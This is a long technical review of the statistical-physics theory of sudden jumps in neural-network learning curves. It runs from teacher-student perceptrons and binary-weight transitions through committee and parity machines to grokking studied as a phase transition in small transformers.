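# Sudden jumps in learning curves: the statistical physics results and their use in debates about AI

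## Background: learning from a teacher, and why smooth improvement was expected

A learning curve plots how often a trained system errs on new cases against the number of examples it trained on. Most people expect the curve to decline smoothly, with each further batch of examples removing a little more of the error. The physicists Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung calculated the curve for some very simple neural networks. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), they showed that the error can drop discontinuously to zero when a network's adjustable numbers can take only discrete values. Their longer account, *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), is the one later writers usually cite.

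### What the curve measures

Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, separates three uses of "learning curve" in machine learning by what is on the horizontal axis: the number of examples, the number of training steps, or the amount of computation. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, use the term only for plots against the number of examples and call a plot against training steps a training curve, but they note that many researchers call both learning curves.

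The 1990 result describes how error changes with the number of training examples. Each point on this learning curve is the average error of networks trained from scratch on many random training sets of the same size. A network that improves abruptly partway through a single training run has a jump in its training curve, which plots error against training time, and that jump may have a different cause.

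The vertical axis is the generalization error, ε, the probability that the trained network gives a wrong answer on a new random input. The training error instead measures mistakes on examples the network has already seen. With two possible answers, guessing gives ε = 1/2.

### Teacher and student

Calculating ε, rather than estimating it from test data, requires knowing the true rule behind the examples, so the physicists invented one. They used the perceptron, a single-layer network that multiplies each of N input numbers by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sum's sign. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels P random inputs. A second perceptron, the student, receives the inputs and labels but not the teacher's weights, and training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce the labels. Because the two perceptrons have the same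 form, at least one setting of the student's weights gives the correct label for every possible input. A rule that the student can match in this way is called realizable.

The inputs are pure noise, with every component an independent random number with mean zero and variance one. This assumption is convenient, but Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, points out that it is also in a sense the worst case. All the information here comes from the labels, whereas real data often fall into clusters that give some indication of the classes even without labels.

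The teacher's N weights can be pictured as an arrow in N-dimensional space. The teacher outputs +1 for every input on the arrow's side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to the arrow, and −1 for every input on the other side. The student has its own arrow and plane. If the angle between the arrows is θ, the planes also meet at angle θ, and the two outputs differ only for inputs in the two opposite wedges of angle θ between the planes. These wedges take up 2θ of the full 2π, and random inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, so the generalization error is ε = θ/π.

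It is convenient to replace the angle by its cosine. Scale both arrows to length √N, multiply matching weights, add the products and divide by N. The result is the overlap R, which equals cos θ, and therefore

ε = (1/π) arccos R.

A student with R = 0 is at right angles to the teacher and does no better than guessing. At R = 1 it agrees with the teacher everywhere. At R = 0.5 the angle between them is 60 degrees and ε = 1/3. The formula also holds for a binary perceptron, in which every weight is +1 or −1. There, R = 0.5 means that three quarters of the student's weights match the teacher's, but the student still gets a third of new cases wrong. When 95 per cent of the weights match (R = 0.9), it gets about 14 per cent wrong.

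### Large systems and a single number

In a small network, the outcome depends partly on chance, through which examples were drawn and where training happened to stop. Physicists remove this randomness as they do for gases and magnets, by letting the system grow without bound. If the number of examples P stayed fixed while the number of weights N increased, the student would learn nothing, as Haussler, Kearns and colleagues explain in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. Physicists therefore let both grow while holding their ratio α = P/N constant. This ratio is called the load, and the limit is called the thermodynamic limit. Results can then be stated for half as many examples as weights, twice as many, or ten times as many, which is how experimenters tend to describe them.

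In this limit the overlap R stops fluctuating from one training set to the next and takes a definite value at each load. A number that summarizes a huge system in this way is called an order parameter. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, compare R to the magnetization of a magnet, which measures how closely its atomic magnets line up. A curve can be truly discontinuous only in this limit. In a finite network any jump is rounded off, and Viering and Loog cite both Sompolinsky and the physicist Manfred Opper for the warning that real transitions will be more gradual than the calculated ones.

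### Gibbs learning

The value of R depends on how the student trains, and real training algorithms are hard to analyse step by step. The physicists avoided this problem by studying Gibbs learning, in which one draws a student at random from all possible settings of the weights, with probability proportional to e^(−E/T). Here E is the number of training examples the student gets wrong, and T, called the temperature, sets the amount of noise in training and has nothing to do with heat. At T = 1, each additional mistake makes a student about 2.7 times less likely. At very high T, mistakes hardly matter and all settings are about equally likely. As T approaches zero, only the students with the fewest mistakes remain, all equally likely.

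Some actual procedures converge to this distribution. For example, a Monte Carlo algorithm changes a weight at random, keeps the change if E falls, and sometimes keeps it even if E rises, more often when T is high. If it runs long enough, it visits each setting of the weights with its Gibbs probability. Kinzel (1997) points out in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* that one can then sum over all possible settings of the weights instead of solving their complicated dynamics.

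Gibbs learning gives the error of a student whose training has run until nothing changes on average. It does not describe how long that takes or what happens along the way, and this limitation matters for nearly everything later writers have done with the theory. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1991), in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, accordingly limited their analysis to stochastic algorithms that lead to a Gibbs distribution. A network trained by another method, or stopped early, may behave differently.

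### Energy, entropy and the two ways to improve

A Gibbs student's overlap R with the teacher depends on the number of mistakes E, which physicists call the energy, and on the number of possible students at each overlap, whose logarithm is the entropy. Students near the teacher make fewer mistakes, so any one of them is more probable than any single student far away. But there are vastly more students far away, because in a space of many dimensions nearly all arrows are almost at right angles to any given one, which puts most possible students near R = 0.

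The probability of finding overlap R is the number of students there multiplied by the probability of each. Both factors depend exponentially on N. In the thermodynamic limit the overlap with the largest product therefore wins outright, even if its advantage per weight is tiny. Physicists express the same thing as finding the minimum of a free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy. Its simplest form applies when training is very noisy and the examples are numerous enough to make up for the noise. Training error and generalization error then become indistinguishable, because the training set covers the space of inputs so thoroughly, and the quantity to minimize is

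(α/T) ε(R) − s(R),

where s(R) is the entropy per weight. With no examples the first term vanishes and the student sits at R = 0, where entropy is greatest. Each increase in load tilts the balance towards the teacher.

Plotted against R, this function is a landscape, and the student is found at its lowest point. If the landscape has a single valley that slides towards R = 1 as the load grows, the student improves gradually. If it has two valleys, the student can instead jump from one to the other, much as water does when it boils. Liquid and vapour each have their own valley in the free energy of water. The liquid's valley is deeper below the boiling point and the vapour's is deeper above it, so at the boiling point the density jumps from one value to a very different one, which makes boiling a first-order transition. Very clean water can stay liquid somewhat above its boiling point, in a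 valley that is no longer the lowest but still has walls around it. Physicists call such a state metastable.

In learning, the load plays the role of temperature. When a valley near the teacher becomes deeper than the one far from it, R jumps and ε drops with it. Learning also has metastable states, so training may not reach the settled state. A student can remain stuck in the far valley at loads where, according to the theory, the settled state is already in the near one.

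### Why people expected a smooth curve

The standard mathematical theory of learning, founded by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, gave reason to expect smooth improvement. It measures the complexity of a class of rules by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension d, the largest number of inputs that rules from the class can label in every possible way. For perceptrons with N continuous weights and no constant term, d = N. Suppose a student makes as few mistakes as possible on m random examples. If the true rule belongs to the class, the student's generalization error is at most of order d/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. If it does not, the error exceeds the best achievable in the class by at most order √(d/m). These bounds hold for any distribution of inputs and any target rule, and they can't be essentially improved without knowledge of the distribution.

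Both expressions fall smoothly as m grows, but they are upper bounds, and the true learning curve can have any shape below them, including a sudden drop. Haussler and colleagues thought that the universality of the bounds could give the impression that true learning curves are also universal and follow the same two formulas.

A simpler bound of the same kind shows why these bounds are loose. Take a finite class of K rules. A rule with error ε agrees with m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that any rule with error above ε agrees with all of them is at most K(1 − ε)^m. Holding this bound fixed at a small value and solving for ε gives a ceiling on the error of roughly (ln K)/m, which also falls smoothly as m grows. But the argument treats every rule with error above ε as if its error were only just above ε, when many have much larger errors and can be ruled out with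 far fewer examples.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason why the classical upper bound can differ from an actual learning curve. The classical theory takes the worst case over all data sources separately at each sample size m, so the worst source can change as m grows, whereas a learning curve is plotted for a single source. Suppose the error under source c is c·e^(−cm), with c anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of these curves falls exponentially, but the highest error at each m follows 1/(em), a slow power law that no single source follows. Bousquet and colleagues cite early experiments by David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro, from 1990 and 1992, that hinted at such gaps because error fell much faster than the worst-case theory suggested.

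Likewise, a sudden drop in an upper bound on the error does not prove that the true learning curve drops suddenly, as Haussler and colleagues warn about their own bounds.

It is harder to tell how many people expected smooth improvement. Viering and Loog report that in their experience most researchers expect more data to help, and they collect statements of this view from textbooks and papers. Most of those statements mean only that error should not rise with more data, which is compatible with a sudden fall. Fewer authors assumed outright that improvement would be smooth.

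### The gradual case

There was a better reason to expect a smooth curve than the bounds: in the most natural version of the teacher-student model, the curve is smooth. Let the weights be continuous. The students at overlap R with the teacher then form a sphere of radius proportional to √(1 − R²), and its volume gives the entropy s(R) = ½ ln(1 − R²), up to a constant. Put this into the free energy, write a for α/T, and set the slope to zero. The landscape has one valley, at

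R = a/√(a² + π²),

which Biehl derives in his tutorial. In terms of the error this is ε = (1/π) arctan(π/a). The error starts at 1/2, reaches 1/4 at a = π, and stands at about 0.097 for a = 10 and 0.050 for a = 20. From there on doubling the examples halves the error, so ε ≈ 1/a. The value of a at which a given error occurs should not be taken literally for ordinary training, since the high-noise shortcut does not give the correct constants. The inverse dependence on the number of examples does survive in the fuller calculations.

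The 1/α decay also holds outside Gibbs learning. In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) proved a formula for the error of students that minimize a convex loss function, which is how practitioners usually train linear classifiers. For logistic regression and for the loss used in support vector machines, the error falls as 1/α if the penalty on large weights is well chosen. No learner can improve on that rate. Simulations with a thousand weights matched the formula closely. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound, of order d/m, gives the same rate when d = N and m = P, so checking that classical theory against this model would have confirmed it. Some other standard bounds, based on Rademacher complexity or on margins, guarantee only the slower rate 1/√α in the same setting.

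The entropy explains why the student approaches the teacher gradually. Each example removes the half of the sphere whose students would label it wrongly, and Lucibello and Malatesta show that the remaining students always form one connected, convex region around the teacher. This region shrinks but never becomes a single point. The entropy term ½ ln(1 − R²) goes to minus infinity as R approaches 1, so at any finite load the student stops a little short of an exact match with the teacher. If the weights can only be +1 or −1, the entropy stays finite at R = 1, which makes a jump to zero error possible.

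## 1989 to 1996: the jump to perfect generalization is found and proved

A binary perceptron has 2^N possible settings of its weights. Because that number is finite, enough examples must rule out every setting except the teacher's. Around 1990 physicists calculated that this happens in a jump. Up to a critical load, most students that fit the examples still have a large error, and just above it only the teacher is left. The finite number of settings does not by itself imply a jump, because the errors of the remaining students could have shrunk gradually instead.

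Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida came close to this result in 1989, when they estimated how many binary perceptrons agree with a teacher on random examples. They estimated that above α ≈ 1.448, only the teacher agrees with all the examples. In 1990 Györgyi put the jump lower, at α = 1.245, or about 1,245 examples for 1,000 weights, for a student that makes no mistakes on its training examples. In the same year, Sompolinsky and colleagues studied noisy training and found that the perfect state coexists with a metastable one over a range of loads. Seung and colleagues then checked approximate versions of the theory against Monte Carlo simulations. The theory matched the simulations numerically at high temperature and still gave the right kind of curve at low temperature. In 1992 *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* brought the calculations together and classified networks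 by the shape of their learning curves.

### The high-noise case, worked through

The jump is easiest to see when training is very noisy. With α/T written as βα, the quantity to minimize is the same as for continuous weights,

f(R) = βα·ε(R) − S(R), with ε(R) = (1/π) arccos R,

and only the entropy changes. A student with overlap R has a fraction (1 + R)/2 of its weights right. Counting the ways to choose which weights are wrong gives

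S(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R) ln(1 + R) + (1 − R) ln(1 − R)].

In Kinzel, this formula has a plus sign in front of the ½. This is a misprint, because a plus sign would make the entropy greatest at R = 1, where there is only one student.

At R = 1 both the error and the entropy are zero, so f = 0 at every load. Another state is favored over this one only if its f is negative, which requires βα to be smaller than S/ε. A few values show where that stops being possible.

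| Error ε | Entropy S | S/ε | f at βα = 1.5 | f at βα = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 1.150 | +0.035 | +0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.315 | 1.575 | −0.015 | +0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.509 | 1.696 | −0.059 | +0.031 |
| 0.4 | 0.645 | 1.612 | −0.045 | +0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.386 | +0.057 | +0.207 |

At βα = 1.5, f is lowest at an error of about a third. As βα rises, that error falls only slightly, to about 0.30, where the ratio S/ε peaks at a value Kinzel gives as 1.69. Once βα exceeds this value, no imperfect state has a negative f, and the settled error drops from 0.30 to 0. The student has about 79 per cent of its weights right just before the drop and all of them just after. At a temperature of 10, the drop comes at roughly 17 examples per weight, compared with the 1.245 that suffice without noise.

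The student cannot reach zero error gradually because the error rises steeply around the teacher. A student with a single wrong weight has an error of about 0.64/√N, which is 2 per cent for a thousand weights. There are only N such students, so they add (ln N)/N, or 0.007, to the entropy, which is too little to offset the extra mistakes. The perfect state therefore sits in a narrow valley, separate from the wide one where most students are.

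Discrete weights alone do not produce this valley. Seung and colleagues also studied a binary-weight network that outputs the weighted sum instead of its sign. Its error, now a squared difference, is proportional to 1 − R, so one wrong weight raises the error by only about 1/N, and the gain in entropy can offset that increase. Minimizing (1 − R)βα − S(R) gives R = tanh(βα), a smooth curve. In this network they found a jump only at low temperatures. It led from poor to good generalization, and the error then decayed exponentially. With the sign as output, the jump went to zero error at every temperature.

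### Trapped students

In the last column of the table, f is lowest at zero error, but it still has a local minimum near ε = 0.3. The two are separated by a barrier that peaks at about ε = 0.1. The local minimum lasts until βα = 2.08, by which point its error has shrunk to about 0.19. A student with random initial weights starts on the high-error side of the barrier. When βα is between 1.69 and 2.08, the student has enough training examples for f to be lowest at the teacher's weights, but it can't reach them through small changes to its own weights without first raising f.

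The height of the wall determines how long the student stays in the dip. At βα = 1.8 the top of the wall is 0.034 higher than the bottom of the dip, so under the Gibbs distribution a student is less likely to be at the top by a factor of about e^(−0.034N). For 32 weights this factor is one third, and the wall hardly matters. For 1,000 weights it is about one in 10^15. A Monte Carlo learner that changes one weight at a time has to pass over the top, which in a large network it will not do in any reasonable time. Its measured learning curve would therefore drop near βα = 2.08 rather than 1.69. Similarly, a student that has already found the teacher's weights keeps them even if someone removes examples until βα is back below 1.69. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

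Sompolinsky and colleagues describe the metastable state at low noise as a spin glass, a term from the physics of disordered magnets for a landscape with many separate low points. More recent algorithms do better than plain Monte Carlo. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), at least four can solve the noiseless problem outside a window of loads from about 1.0 to 1.5. Below the window, many students fit the examples, and an algorithm needs to find only one of them. Above it, the algorithms find the teacher. The theoretical jump, at 1.245, lies inside the window, so these methods may miss the teacher at loads where the examples already determine it.

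In *The Copycat Perceptron*, Catania, Decelle and Seoane (2023) study whether a group of binary students can get over the barriers when a force pulls their weights together. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) studies a change that makes the trap worse, replacing the sign with an output that alternates between +1 and −1 as the weighted sum grows. Faster alternation can make the load at which message-passing algorithms recover the teacher arbitrarily high. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) covers the related task of fitting random labels, with no teacher. It shows that algorithms whose output changes little when the data change slightly cannot reliably reach a solution that has no others near it.

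### From calculation to proof

The value 1.245 came from the replica method, which averages the logarithm of the number of surviving students over all training sets. To do this, it calculates the average of the nth power of that number for whole numbers n, then lets n go to zero. Haussler and colleagues accepted that the method gives exact results when used correctly, but noted that nobody had rigorously justified one of its steps, an exchange of two limits.

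Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, gave a proof that avoids it. They showed that at α = 2.0821, with inputs of random +1s and −1s, the probability that any wrong binary perceptron fits all the examples vanishes as the network grows. Their numerical results suggested that the same holds down to about 1.5. Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, extended the proof down to 1.44797. Above that value, the expected number of wrong perceptrons that fit all the examples shrinks towards zero as the number of weights grows, while below it the expected number grows exponentially.

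Haussler and colleagues put the counting argument in a general form, which they published in full in 1996. They sort the students into shells by the number of wrong weights, so that all students in a shell have the same error ε. Multiplying the number of students in a shell by each one's chance of fitting αN examples, (1 − ε)^(αN), gives an expected number of survivors of about

exp{N[S(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)]}.

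If the bracket is negative, the shell is almost certainly empty in a large network. A shell empties at a load of S(ε)/(−ln(1 − ε)), which is 1.41 for ε = 0.2, about 1.448 for ε near 0.25, and 1.43 for ε = 0.3. The shells with an error of about a quarter are therefore the last to empty, and those close to the teacher empty at smaller loads. Any student that fits more than 1.448N examples must be the teacher.

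Replacing ln(1 − ε) with −ε turns the bracket into the high-noise free energy with its sign reversed. Baum and Lyuu's 2.0821 matches, to four decimals, the point where that free energy loses its second minimum, so they probably used this cruder estimate.

The same count shows that an individual student's error can't fall gradually to zero. Haussler and colleagues found that below the critical load, the imperfect students that still fit all the examples lie in a ring around the teacher, with an empty gap between the ring and the teacher. At α = 1.245 the formula puts the ring's inner edge at an error of about 0.13, so a student that fits all the examples is either exactly right or wrong on at least about 13 per cent of new cases. The jump also can't come before α = 1. The teacher has N binary weights and each label carries at most one bit, so identifying the teacher takes at least N examples.

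The proofs leave a gap between 1.245 and 1.448 because they use the average number of survivors, which a few unusual training sets can dominate. Similar students tend to give the same answers, so they often survive or fail together. For 1,000 weights and α = 1.4, the formula gives an average of more than a million wrong survivors, yet by the replica calculation a typical training set leaves none. The upper bound of 1.448 is still valid, because an average close to zero guarantees that survivors are rare. The replica method locates the jump itself because it averages the logarithm of the number of survivors, which an occasional training set with many survivors hardly affects.

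Even the looser figure improves greatly on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bound and the simple bound for finite classes. Those two bounds fall roughly as N/m for m examples, and they imply perfect generalization only once they drop below the smallest possible nonzero error, which is of order 1/√N. That takes about N^(3/2) examples, or around 32,000 for 1,000 weights, compared with 1,448 from the shell count and 1,245 from the replica calculation.

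### Which networks jump

*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* calls a network smooth if its weights vary continuously and its output changes smoothly. The error of a smooth network eventually falls as an inverse power of the number of examples. Nonsmooth networks can jump from poor to perfect generalization if the rule is realizable, but some improve gradually, such as the perceptron with continuous weights, whose output is abrupt. The result for smooth networks applies only to the far end of the learning curve, so it does not rule out an earlier jump to an error above zero, which matters for multilayer networks.

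For single-layer perceptrons learning realizable rules, two approximations came very close to the replica results: the high-noise limit and the annealed approximation, which uses the average number of survivors much as the counting argument does. The 1992 classification rests partly on the assumption that they work equally well for networks with more layers.

Two other models show that the jump depends on the details of the weights and the output. In *Training a perceptron in a discrete weight space*, the weights can take more than two values. A finite network still reaches exactly zero error, but the number of examples it needs grows without limit as the number of allowed values increases and the model approaches the continuous case. A periodic output can also cause a jump when the weights are continuous. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron*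 (2026) shows this for a teacher with weights drawn from a sphere, as in the gradual case.

If the rule is unrealizable, the two approximations generally fail to predict the shape of the curve, and adding noise during training can sometimes reduce the error on new cases. The landscape can also contain many equally good settings of the weights, separated by high barriers.

Haussler and colleagues examined how much mismatch between student and teacher the jump can survive. They took a teacher with every weight equal to +1 and required a small fraction of each student's weights to be −1. In their bound, the jump disappears once the best achievable error exceeds 0.01224, which corresponds to one weight in about 2,700 forced to be wrong. In a second model, they added random noise to the teacher's inputs. The jump then survives as long as the best achievable error is below 0.01969, or noise of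 about 6 per cent of the input's own spread, but it no longer takes the error straight to that best value. Both limits apply to upper bounds on the error, and the true curves may keep their jumps under somewhat larger mismatches. Still, a jump that depends on an exact match between student and teacher is a poor guide to problems where no network fits the data perfectly.

The rule being learned can matter as much as the network. Haussler and colleagues give an example with N random yes-or-no variables, where each candidate rule answers "yes" only when all the variables on its list are "yes".

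Suppose first that the true rule has an empty list and so always answers "yes". Each example then rules out every variable that is "no" in it, which is about half of those remaining. After roughly log₂ N examples, or 10 for a thousand variables, all the variables have been ruled out. Until then, a student may still have at least one variable in its list, which makes it wrong at least half the time. When examples are counted in units of log₂ N, the guarantee therefore changes suddenly from no generalization to perfect generalization. The older bounds also predict perfect learning here, but only after a number of examples proportional to N.

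If the true rule always answers "no", a student with a long list is nearly right, because random inputs seldom satisfy the whole list. Candidate rules therefore exist at every level of error down to almost zero, and the bound on the error declines slowly, roughly as (log α)/α, where α here counts examples in units of log N. The inputs and the candidate rules are the same in both cases; only the true rule differs. For the binary perceptron, the choice of true rule makes no such difference, because every setting of the weights has the same arrangement of students around it.

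A curve can also have more than one jump. If the number of rules at each error level has two peaks, the bound can drop first to an intermediate error and later to zero. Haussler and colleagues proved that, for suitably constructed rules, the error of the worst student that fits the examples also follows such a curve.

### Rounding in networks of ordinary size

Computers can check the theory directly only for small networks. Exhaustive enumeration, which tests every possible student, had reached N = 32, or about 4.3 billion students. Haussler and colleagues report that the results were consistent with a jump at 1.245. Lyuu and Rivin carried their numerical calculations to just over a million weights, but those concern the expected number of survivors and involve no search through students.

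At N = 32 the averaged curve falls gradually. Any single student's error still ends with a sudden drop to zero from at least 11 per cent, the error caused by one wrong weight out of 32. But the last wrong student is ruled out at a different load for each training set, so averaging over many sets smooths out the drops. A smooth average therefore does not rule out abrupt improvement in individual runs.

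The studies of practical learners that Viering and Loog review mostly report smooth curves, often power laws. For large neural networks, some of these power laws hold over several orders of magnitude in the number of examples, though with very little data the networks do no better than guessing. Viering and Loog consider the power law only a good candidate, because many of the studies tested no other formula. In one set of experiments on artificial problems, neural networks had exponential curves when the input features were binary and power laws when they were real numbers. This resembles the physicists' contrast between discrete and continuous weights, but the difference here is in the inputs, and neither curve contains a jump.

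## 1992 to 2026: from multilayer networks to grokking

The jump in the binary perceptron's learning curve depends on its discrete weights, but the learning curves of networks with a second layer can jump even when the weights are continuous. The hidden units in these networks, the perceptrons between the input and the output, start out interchangeable, and past a critical load each takes on a different role.

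In a committee machine, the output is the majority vote of several perceptrons that receive the same input. Kinzel describes a student committee with three members and binary weights that learns, under high noise, from a teacher that is a single binary perceptron. With few examples, all three members overlap equally with the teacher, and the error falls smoothly. Then one member's weights suddenly match the teacher's exactly, and the error drops. The majority is now wrong only when both other members are wrong, which would happen a quarter of the time if they answered at random. With more examples, a second member jumps to the teacher's weights and the error falls to zero. The third vote no longer matters, so the third member's overlap with the teacher goes to zero, where its entropy is greatest.

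The soft committee machine has continuous weights and adds up smooth outputs instead of counting votes. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* covers a student and a teacher with the same number of hidden units. At low loads, every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit, and according to the review *Neural networks* (2023), a committee machine with so few examples behaves like a linear model. At a critical load, each student unit begins to align with a different teacher unit, which physicists call specialization. With two hidden units, the alignment grows continuously from zero, so the learning curve has a kink but no jump, while with three or more the alignment jumps.

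*Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* attributes the perfect generalization of binary networks to "a completely different mechanism", the freezing of a discrete set of weight settings. Modern networks have effectively continuous weights, so specialization is the more likely model for any first-order transitions they have.

### The parity machine

A parity machine multiplies its members' outputs, so changing any one member's output flips the result. In Kinzel's version, each of the K members receives its own share of the inputs, and the teacher is another parity machine of the same form. The student fits every training example, yet its error on new inputs stays at 1/2 until the load α passes a critical value. The error then drops abruptly, after which it declines as 1/α.

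The multiplication explains why partial learning is worth so little. If member i disagrees with its counterpart in the teacher on a fraction ε_i of inputs, the whole network's error is

ε = ½[1 − (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂)…(1 − 2ε_K)].

Three members that each agree with their counterparts three quarters of the time give an error of 7/16, barely better than chance. If even one member is at chance, so is the network. When all members have a small overlap R with their counterparts, the improvement is proportional to R^K, while the entropy lost is proportional to R². With three or more members, the entropy loss outweighs the improvement near R = 0, at least in the simple high-noise free energy. The student therefore stays at zero overlap until it jumps to a distant, much better state.

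*Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations* describes the same situation without noise. Below the critical load, the students that fit the examples form an exponentially large number of separate regions, and the teacher lies in only one of them. A typical student has no overlap with the teacher. When the number of members K is large, the critical load is about log₂ K examples per weight, which gives four for 16 members. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* calls the delayed start of generalization an "Aha effect" and finds that such transitions mostly persist with noise, though at different loads.

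The parity machine's jump is the classical result most similar to grokking. In both, a network fits its training data perfectly while performing at chance on new cases, then suddenly generalizes. The parity machine generalizes when it has more examples, whereas a grokking network does so after further training on the same examples, long after it has fitted them.

The parity machine can also be hard to train. *The committee machine* (2018) reports that with two hidden units and binary weights, perfect generalization becomes possible at about 2.00 examples per input, or one per weight, which is the fewest that could suffice. A message-passing algorithm achieves perfect generalization only at about 3.03 examples per input.

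### Plateaus and wider networks

Physicists in the 1990s also studied learning over time. In online learning, the student adjusts its weights after each new example and never sees that example again, so the number of examples also measures training time. Kinzel describes a student and a teacher with three hidden units each. In a very large network, 15 overlaps are enough to track the student's progress: nine between student and teacher units and six among the student's own units. The error falls quickly at first, barely changes for a long time, and then suddenly falls again.

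This plateau occurs because the 15 overlaps approach a point that attracts them from almost every direction but weakly repels them in one or a few. They drift away slowly at first and then faster, until they reach a state with zero error. A training curve can therefore have a long delay and a sudden fall without any barrier or metastable state. Unlike grokking, however, online learning has no gap between training error and generalization error, because the student has no fixed training set to memorize.

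In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues found specialization in much wider networks, with comparable numbers of hidden units and inputs. At low loads, the student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights. Past a transition, it aligns with the weights themselves and its error falls faster. If the hidden units square their inputs, the transition requires discrete weights. With the widely used ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, it also occurs with continuous weights. For one ReLU network with half as many hidden units as inputs, Barbier and colleagues put the transition at about 5.54d² examples for d inputs, or roughly 11 per first-layer weight. For some other hidden-unit functions, the error stays constant up to the transition and then drops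 suddenly, much as in the parity machine.

Ordinary training may never reach the specialized state. In simulations with binary first-layer weights and discrete output weights, the student reached it only when it started near the teacher's weights. With continuous first-layer weights, Adam, a standard training algorithm, sometimes found it, but the time needed seemed to grow exponentially with d. For continuous output weights, it was unclear from the simulations whether the state is hard to find. The theory relies on the replica method and an unproved assumption about the statistics of the network's outputs, but its predictions agree well with simulations.

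### From deep learning to grokking

In *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017), Martin and Mahoney urged machine-learning researchers to return to the physicists' results. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had recently shown that deep networks can fit training data even when the labels are random. The usual error bounds did little to explain this. Martin and Mahoney proposed a model with two controls, effective load and effective temperature. Randomizing some labels lowers the load, because fewer examples carry information about the rule, and stopping training early raises the temperature. A network pushed below its critical load would still fit its training data but do badly on new cases, and early stopping could restore its performance on them.

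They based this picture on simple models, including committee and parity machines, and did not calculate a critical load for any deep network. They also warned against using it for broad claims about realistic systems, which have many more controls. Their paper shows that the old theory allows such behavior but does not establish that deep networks fail for this reason.

Five years later, Alethea Power and colleagues reported the behavior they named grokking. A standard example is modular addition, in which a network must give the remainder when a + b is divided by a prime p. For p = 97 there are 9,409 ordered pairs (a, b), and the network trains on a fraction of them. It soon answers all its training pairs correctly but does badly on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rises abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

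Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel connected this behavior to the earlier theory in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), citing the 1992 paper by Seung and colleagues among the work on phase transitions in learning. They pointed out that grokking also occurs as the number of examples changes, so they could study fully trained networks, whose weights follow a Gibbs distribution, without analyzing the course of training.

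They analysed two networks with continuous weights. One learns a teacher that adds a small cubic term to a linear function, and the other learns modular addition. In the first, the order parameter is the overlap between a single hidden unit's weights and the teacher's direction. In the second, it is the strength of one frequency in a unit's weights, since regular waves can represent addition on a circle. Both networks have three phases:

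- In Gaussian feature learning, the overlaps of all hidden units fluctuate around zero, and the network adapts only gradually to the task.
- In the first mixture phase, some units have moved to a distinct state with a large overlap, while the others remain near zero.
- In the second mixture phase, practically all units have a large overlap.

For the cubic teacher, the transition out of the first phase depends on one combination of settings,

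u = P²σ_a²/(σ⁴dH),

where P is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, H the number of hidden units, σ² the training noise and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. Doubling the number of examples quadruples u, while doubling the width halves it. The critical value is u ≈ 30.2 when the cubic term has a coefficient of −0.3. With the settings of their experiment (3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 hidden units), the formula gives this value at σ² ≈ 0.18. Their simulated networks began to learn the cubic term at about that noise level, and the change grew sharper as they scaled the networks up.

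In this theory, individual hidden units jump to a new state, while the network's error changes more gradually. Each unit that jumps reduces the remaining error, which makes jumping less advantageous for the other units. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapor in a shrinking container, where droplets form a few at a time because each one relieves the pressure. In the modular-addition network, the remaining error falls by about 30 per cent across the first mixture phase, as σ² goes from 0.227 to 0.175. The theory therefore predicts a sudden bend in the error curve rather than an immediate drop to zero like the binary perceptron's.

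A more serious difficulty is that the main approximation removes the gap between training error and error on new cases. It replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which Rubin and colleagues say "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking". In the modular-addition calculation, the network trains on every possible pair, so there are no new cases to test. The paper reports that with finite training sets, the hidden units change in the same way and the gap appears. Still, the theory explains how a network abruptly acquires useful internal features, but not why it fits its training data so long before that.

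### Testing for a true transition

A steep curve is weak evidence of a phase transition, because a smooth change can also look steep. Physicists distinguish the two by changing the size of the system. As the system grows, a true transition keeps getting sharper and its location settles at one value of the control parameter, while a smooth change eventually stops getting sharper. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the strictest test of this kind so far to grokking.

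They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on modular addition. The prime modulus p was the system size, and the fraction of pairs used for training was the control parameter. Their first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten training fractions and 50 random starts for each combination, or 6,500 runs. Their order parameter was the logarithm of the ratio between the variance of the network's internal activity in its five strongest directions and the variance in all the others. The ratio rises when a few regular patterns replace diffuse activity.

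They calculated a Binder cumulant, a standard diagnostic of phase transitions, from the averages of the second and fourth powers of this order parameter over the 50 starts. At a true transition, the cumulant curves for different sizes should cross at about the same training fraction. The curves crossed near 0.390. In a second sweep, with six primes up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions, they crossed at 0.418, and the spread between crossings fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

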